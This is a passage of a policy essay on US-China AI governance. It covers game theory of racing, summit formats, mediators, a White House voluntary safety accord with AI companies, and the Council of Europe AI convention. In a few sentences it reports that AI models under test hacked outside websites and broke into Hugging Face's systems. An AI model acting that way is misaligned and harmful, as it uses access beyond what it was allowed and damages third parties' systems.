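| Both race | 1 | −1 |

Without a shared danger, the United States does better by racing, whether or not China races. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which an article in China-US Focus uses to describe AI governance between the two countries.

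The danger of disaster makes restraint the better choice for the United States if China also shows restraint, with a payoff of 3 against 2 for racing. If China races, racing is still better, at −1 against −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race.

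In a stag hunt, restraint is the better choice for a country only if it is confident enough that the other will also show restraint. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the United States should restrain itself if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. With a 6 per cent risk, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. At 5 per cent or below, restraint is never better than racing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point without the numbers and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes as a substitute for trust.

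The argument for restraint therefore has at least three premises: racing endangers both countries, winning is not worth that danger, and each government can tell what the other is doing. Bessent disputes two of them. He values winning far above the 4 in the table when he says "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," and he shows very little confidence in the Chinese when he says they won't pause. Someone who accepts his estimates can rationally choose to race.

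The argument also treats each country as a single player, although companies do most of the AI development. But American companies might not resist a government that wanted slower development at the frontier, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for it in September.

### The case for talking without signing

R Street, an American free-market think tank, thinks the United States should talk to China about AI but avoid formal limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, draws on two treaties that failed in different ways. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the other powers planned their fleets around the limits, and then Japan left and built without them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and stayed in it while secretly running one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street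 expects AI to combine both risks, because AI has no equivalent of battleship tonnage and a research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same as one that violated it.

The two cases do not show that the United States gave up much under the treaties. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, so the United States had already decided to give up what the convention banned. The US Navy did not build all the ships that the naval treaties allowed, mainly because Congress would not pay for them. R Street's argument about checking compliance is stronger. The convention had no inspections, and the tools for detecting whether a country is secretly training a large model are not ready.

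R Street also says little about the downsides of having no limits. It wrote two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had hacked outside websites. Such incidents make the shared danger and the value of restraint look greater, but they don't make it easier to tell whether the other side is restraining itself.

A text like the Final Act would meet some of R Street's objections. R Street accepts voluntary norms, crisis channels and efforts to build a consensus on military AI, and a political commitment could contain all of these without capping what American companies may build. R Street warns that talks drift towards binding constraints. The rules on military exercises did move from voluntary invitations in 1975 to compulsory inspections in 1986, but each step needed the consent of every government and applied to all of them.

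R Street also objects that the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms" for AI safety. Bessent's officials know what a chip licence is worth to China, but they are less able to judge whether a Chinese safety test or a report on a training run is worth a licence in return. Engineers would therefore have to join the talks before any such trade, much as specialists took over from the ambassadors at Dipoli.

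## Who would take part in AI talks, and could human rights be on the agenda?

A deal exchanging chip licences for safety tests would need the consent of only two governments, whereas the Final Act needed the consent of 35. Delegations from outside the two superpowers contributed much of the Act's content and most of the pressure for Basket III. Governments have tried several forms of AI talks since 2023, but none has yet brought the two leading powers and the rest of the world into one serious negotiation.

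### Two powers, everyone, or rival clubs

The British summit of November 2023 came closest to a conference of equals. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text did too little on global governance and national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement was not legally binding, so fear of legal obligations can't explain the refusals.

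The United States and China joined more than 80 governments in endorsing a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, although the American delegation said there that it rejected global governance of AI. *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion article in Arab News, interprets the American position as support for voluntary coordination only. By August, Brookings had published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

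Every country can take part in AI talks at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise evidence without recommending policies. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under the CSCE's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the panel unless other governments changed it to win US agreement. Majority voting produced a panel quickly, but the country with the most advanced AI companies has no stake in its success.

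China has meanwhile built an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Lingua Sinica, a research site on Chinese media, lists the founders, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and notes that no major Western economy joined.

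| Format | Example | Who takes part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers | US-China dialogue | Two governments | Regular talks and an incident channel agreed in September |
| Broad conference | AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, more than 80 governments in 2026 | Declarations only; Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027 |
| Broad conference | UN dialogue and panel | All UN members; 40 experts | Panel appointed against American opposition |
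| Club | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Founding agreement signed in July |
| Club | Council of Europe AI convention | 20 states and the EU | Signed, but short of the ratifications it needs |

None of the Shanghai organisation's founders has signed the Council of Europe's convention, and only four of them (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) signed the Bletchley Declaration.

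Clubs need not prevent a wider agreement. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were clubs too, and drafts that NATO and the European Community prepared in advance sped up the talks at Dipoli. But those alliances brought their drafts to the same conference, while the AI clubs have no common negotiation.

Talks between just the United States and China are faster and include the governments of the countries where most frontier developers are based, but their agenda may be narrow. Brookings recommends limiting the dialogue to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leaving out export controls and policy on open models. That would make the meetings easier to hold but remove subjects on which the two sides could trade concessions. The two governments may not be equipped for a broader agenda. Asia Society argues that neither has an institution that combines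 the skill to test models with authority over national security and industrial policy.

Two governments also cannot deliver everything by themselves. A register of chips would need help from the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, from Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, and from countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres that serve foreign customers. Beijing would object to a seat for Taiwan, but the hosts could copy Finland's 1969 promise that attendance implied no recognition. Taiwan already takes part in the APEC economic forum under a similar formula, as "Chinese Taipei".

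### Which states could mediate?

The neutral states in Geneva had seats, vetoes and an interest in the result. A mediator between the United States and China would have none of these unless both countries invited it. It would need the trust of both sides, something useful to offer, and enough expertise to tell a harmless compromise from a loophole, and no country clearly has all three.

Singapore comes close. It has a government AI safety institute, and in 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions agreed on priorities for safety research. But the American chip rule of November 2026 treats it as a place from which buyers might divert chips, which suggests that Washington doesn't fully trust it.

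Switzerland hosted the first US-China talks on AI in 2024. It also has engineers who understand the subject, since its two federal institutes of technology helped build Apertus, an openly published language model. Switzerland has signed the Council of Europe's convention, but that need not disqualify it as a neutral party, because the neutral states of 1975 clearly sided with the West on Basket III.

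The United Arab Emirates can offer money and computing power, but American officials have long worried about its technology links with China. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya belong to the Shanghai organisation and signed the Bletchley Declaration, so they could carry proposals between groups, but they have less experience of testing frontier models. Britain has one of the strongest government testing teams but is too close an American ally for Beijing to see it as neutral.

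A group could combine these strengths, as the seven neutral and non-aligned states did. Its most useful contribution might be a place to test models. Chinese and American experts could run the same tests on the same published model in a Swiss or Singaporean laboratory and see whether their methods gave similar results. Neither side would have to visit the other's companies. This idea is an inference from the Geneva talks, and no government has proposed it.

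Private institutions already do some of the preparatory work. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. The organisers say in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that mutual interest, not mutual trust, has kept these talks going. The talks can explore a subject before governments have fixed positions to defend, but because they cannot commit anyone, they resemble the informal contacts before Dipoli more than the mediation of 1974.

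### Companies are not armies

In 1975, a defence minister who promised notice of a military exercise could order a general to send it. An American official who promised China notice of a new AI model would need a law or the developer's cooperation. The Chinese government has more direct control over its developers, because since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. The same commitment could therefore bind Chinese companies within weeks while American companies remained free to dispute it.

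Companies can also make commitments themselves. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish, by the Paris summit, the risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. Several missed that deadline. The Council of Europe (2026) has since signed a cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with Microsoft, so an intergovernmental body can deal with a firm without waiting for its home government.

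The most important company promise so far came on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The signers endorse four layers of protection: internal controls, internal audits, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signers also say it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the internal controls would cover a model's abilities and alignment, and staff would have the power to stop models from hacking into other systems.

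Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase that recalls the OSCE's "politically binding" commitments. He said he would name someone to oversee it and also suggested a committee of about ten people.

Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, judges the pact by the standard American law sets for those agreements. They must be effective, verifiable, enforceable and open to monitoring by officials. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" just once, when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. The wording of the 1975 Final Act is firmer, because it says that states "will" announce large military exercises.

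Martin's deeper objection is that a company will move engineers and computing power to safety only if that is as profitable as making its models more capable, and the accord does not change what is profitable. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies may define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary rules need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them.

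The accord has defenders. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post from the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step and sees a path towards an industry standard, but admits that it leaves questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", which is a fair defence if a second step follows. The Final Act's rules on military exercises were almost as loose at first and became strict eleven years later.

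But those rules improved partly because rivals complained about one another at scheduled meetings. Trump predicted something similar for the companies: "They're going to be policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company might gain customers by exposing a competitor's carelessness, but a public quarrel about safety would also make regulation more likely, and the companies share an interest in avoiding that. The Soviet Union and the United States had no comparable reason to protect each other's reputation.

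The accord also has limited value in talks with China. Chinese negotiators want evidence that American rules bind American companies, and a statement of what companies believe they should do is not evidence of that. Published audit reports would be better, but under the accord the reports go to each company's own directors.

### A human rights treaty with a large exemption

The Council of Europe's convention shows how much governments that mostly agree with one another will promise about AI and human rights. The organisation, which is separate from the European Union, adopted the text in May 2024 after 18 months of negotiation that included the United States, Japan and Israel. Unlike the Final Act, the convention is a treaty. It requires public authorities to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide for transparency and oversight. The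 preamble opposes the use of AI for repression through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices".

Article 3 narrows the duties considerably. Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, no party has to apply the convention to activities that protect "its national security interests". Those activities must still comply with existing international law, including human rights law, so the exemption removes only the new duties. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, nor does it cover most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

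ECNL (2023), a European organisation that works on the legal rights of civil society groups, had argued against a blanket exemption during the negotiations. Older human rights treaties let governments restrict some rights for national security, but only if the restriction is set out in law, necessary and proportionate. A government relying on Article 3 does not have to meet that test under the AI convention, although it may still have to under the older treaties.

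Companies also have a kind of exemption, because each state chooses whether to apply the convention's rules to private firms or to address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU relies on its own AI Act. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* attributes this option to the United States, which might otherwise have walked out. It adds that negotiators excluded non-governmental organisations from the drafting committee at Washington's request. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from the negotiating documents, which show the level of protection falling.

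The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. As of 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, according to a Dutch government register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU did so on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

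Javadi predicted that the UN might go further and adopt a strict treaty that the great powers would then refuse to sign. Governments at the UN have so far avoided that problem by choosing a dialogue and a panel. His broader point has held up well. If a group of mostly democratic states would not accept new duties for their security services, a text with China as a party would hardly include them. In Geneva in 1974, Soviet negotiators wanted a clause on "laws and customs" that would let each government decide when the promises applied. The other side talked them out of it, but the security exemption does roughly the same thing.

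### What Beijing learned from the Soviet collapse

Chinese leaders have studied the end of the Soviet Union closely. According to a leaked summary, Xi Jinping told officials in December 2012 that the Soviet party fell because its ideals had wavered, and that in the end nobody was "man enough to stand up and resist". A party directive of April 2013, known as Document No. 9, warned officials against "universal values", independent journalism and Western ideas of civil society. A court later jailed the journalist Gao Yu for leaking it.

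Chinese scholars have drawn more varied lessons from the Soviet collapse. David Shambaugh, an American political scientist who surveyed their work in a 2008 book, found that many blamed economic stagnation and a rigid party as well as Western subversion and Gorbachev. Some of them wanted the Chinese party to adapt to avoid the same fate. Neither Xi's speech nor the directive mentions the Final Act, but both treat the spread of Western political ideas as a danger, so it is fairly safe to infer that Beijing would see a new Basket III as a trap.

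China's government has also had citizens quote its promises back to it. China signed the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. In December 2008 more than 300 people published Charter 08, named after Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. They cited the signing and a human rights clause in China's constitution as progress, but said that most such progress existed only on paper. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of the charter's main authors, to eleven years in prison, and he died in custody in 2017.

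The Czechoslovak signatories had also gone to prison, so arrests alone do not prove such promises are useless. But Gorbachev's Soviet Union wanted things from the West that it could get only by releasing people. China is richer and less isolated, and the United States has not made human rights one of its aims in the AI talks.

Chinese diplomats do accept general wording on human rights. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, lists the protection of human rights among the matters that governments need to address. But the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and India, promised in 2025 to develop trustworthy AI while "respecting national sovereignty". Lingua Sinica explains that in Chinese official usage this phrase usually refers to standards centred on the state, not on citizens.

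### Smaller promises that a citizen could use

Leaving human rights out would make an agreement on accidents or dangerous models much easier to reach. Someone who expects an AI disaster within a few years may reasonably accept that omission. But governments could then adopt safety measures that help them watch their own people, such as checks on who uses computing power and for what, and those people would have no human rights commitments in the agreement to cite.

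As a compromise, the two governments could promise specific protections without using the term "human rights". The last promise in the next table restates the understanding that Scott Bessent announced in Shenzhen. The others are inferences, not proposals from either government.

| Promise | Who could cite it | How they would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when AI made a serious decision about them, and have a person review it within 30 days of a request | Applicants for loans, jobs or benefits | No answer by day 31 |
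| Publish a list of incidents in which AI harmed users | Users and reporters | A known incident is missing |
| Let employees report dangers without punishment | Engineers | A dismissal after a report |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Almost nobody outside the armed forces | They probably could not |

The first promise would require little change from China, whose 2021 data protection law already lets people ask for an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and refuse decisions that a machine makes alone. The United States might find the promise harder to accept because it has no general federal law of this kind. The time limit matters because anyone can check whether it has been met, whereas Soviet officials could always claim to have considered an application "favourably".

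A commitment to human control is a much weaker basis for complaint, at least in the military form the two governments have discussed, because citizens would have no standing to complain and no way to check whether it was being kept. It may still be worth having for other reasons.

China's rules for AI services require their output to reflect "core socialist values", and officials could use a promise of user protection to justify censorship as protection from harmful content. The promise would therefore have to name specific protections, such as a right to an explanation or a review, and avoid the term "harm". Even then, it would not help a dissident whom the police track with facial recognition, because no Chinese government is likely to apply it to state security. Governments that want to protect dissidents would do better to strengthen the Council of Europe's convention among themselves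 than to hope for a clause that Beijing would sign but not follow.

### Who would notice a broken promise?

The Helsinki monitors worked from private apartments with typewriters, and they could learn about a refused visa from the family that had applied for it. Much AI misconduct happens inside companies and security agencies, so anyone monitoring it would need technical skill or an inside source.

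Outside researchers have examined Chinese surveillance systems without needing Beijing's permission, even in Xinjiang, where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch, the successor to Helsinki Watch, took apart a mobile app used by police there and found that the system flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using unusual amounts of electricity. The same year a Dutch researcher, Victor Gevers, came across an unprotected database in which a Chinese facial recognition company held the records of more than 2.5 million people. These investigations depended on luck or on getting hold of the software.

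In the United States, leaks and lawsuits provide some scrutiny of AI companies, so journalists and judges could test an American company's promise even if the government preferred not to. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A legal advocacy group then helped bring a class action over the break-in under California's computer crime law. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

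Chinese insiders take far greater risks. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who reported a dangerous AI model to a foreign newspaper could be charged with leaking state secrets.

A promise that relied on whistleblowers would bind the United States more tightly than China, because whistleblowers in China face a greater risk of prison, and American officials would have good reason to object. Suppose 200 people in each country know about a serious breach, and each decides independently whether to report it. If each American has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. If the risk of prison cuts each person's chance in China to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report there is about 18 per cent.

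Checking some promises depends less on insiders. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and users know whether they received a promised review. If they didn't, foreign governments could raise their cases, as Western delegations raised the cases of Soviet families, if the two powers had agreed to meet again and to allow such questions.
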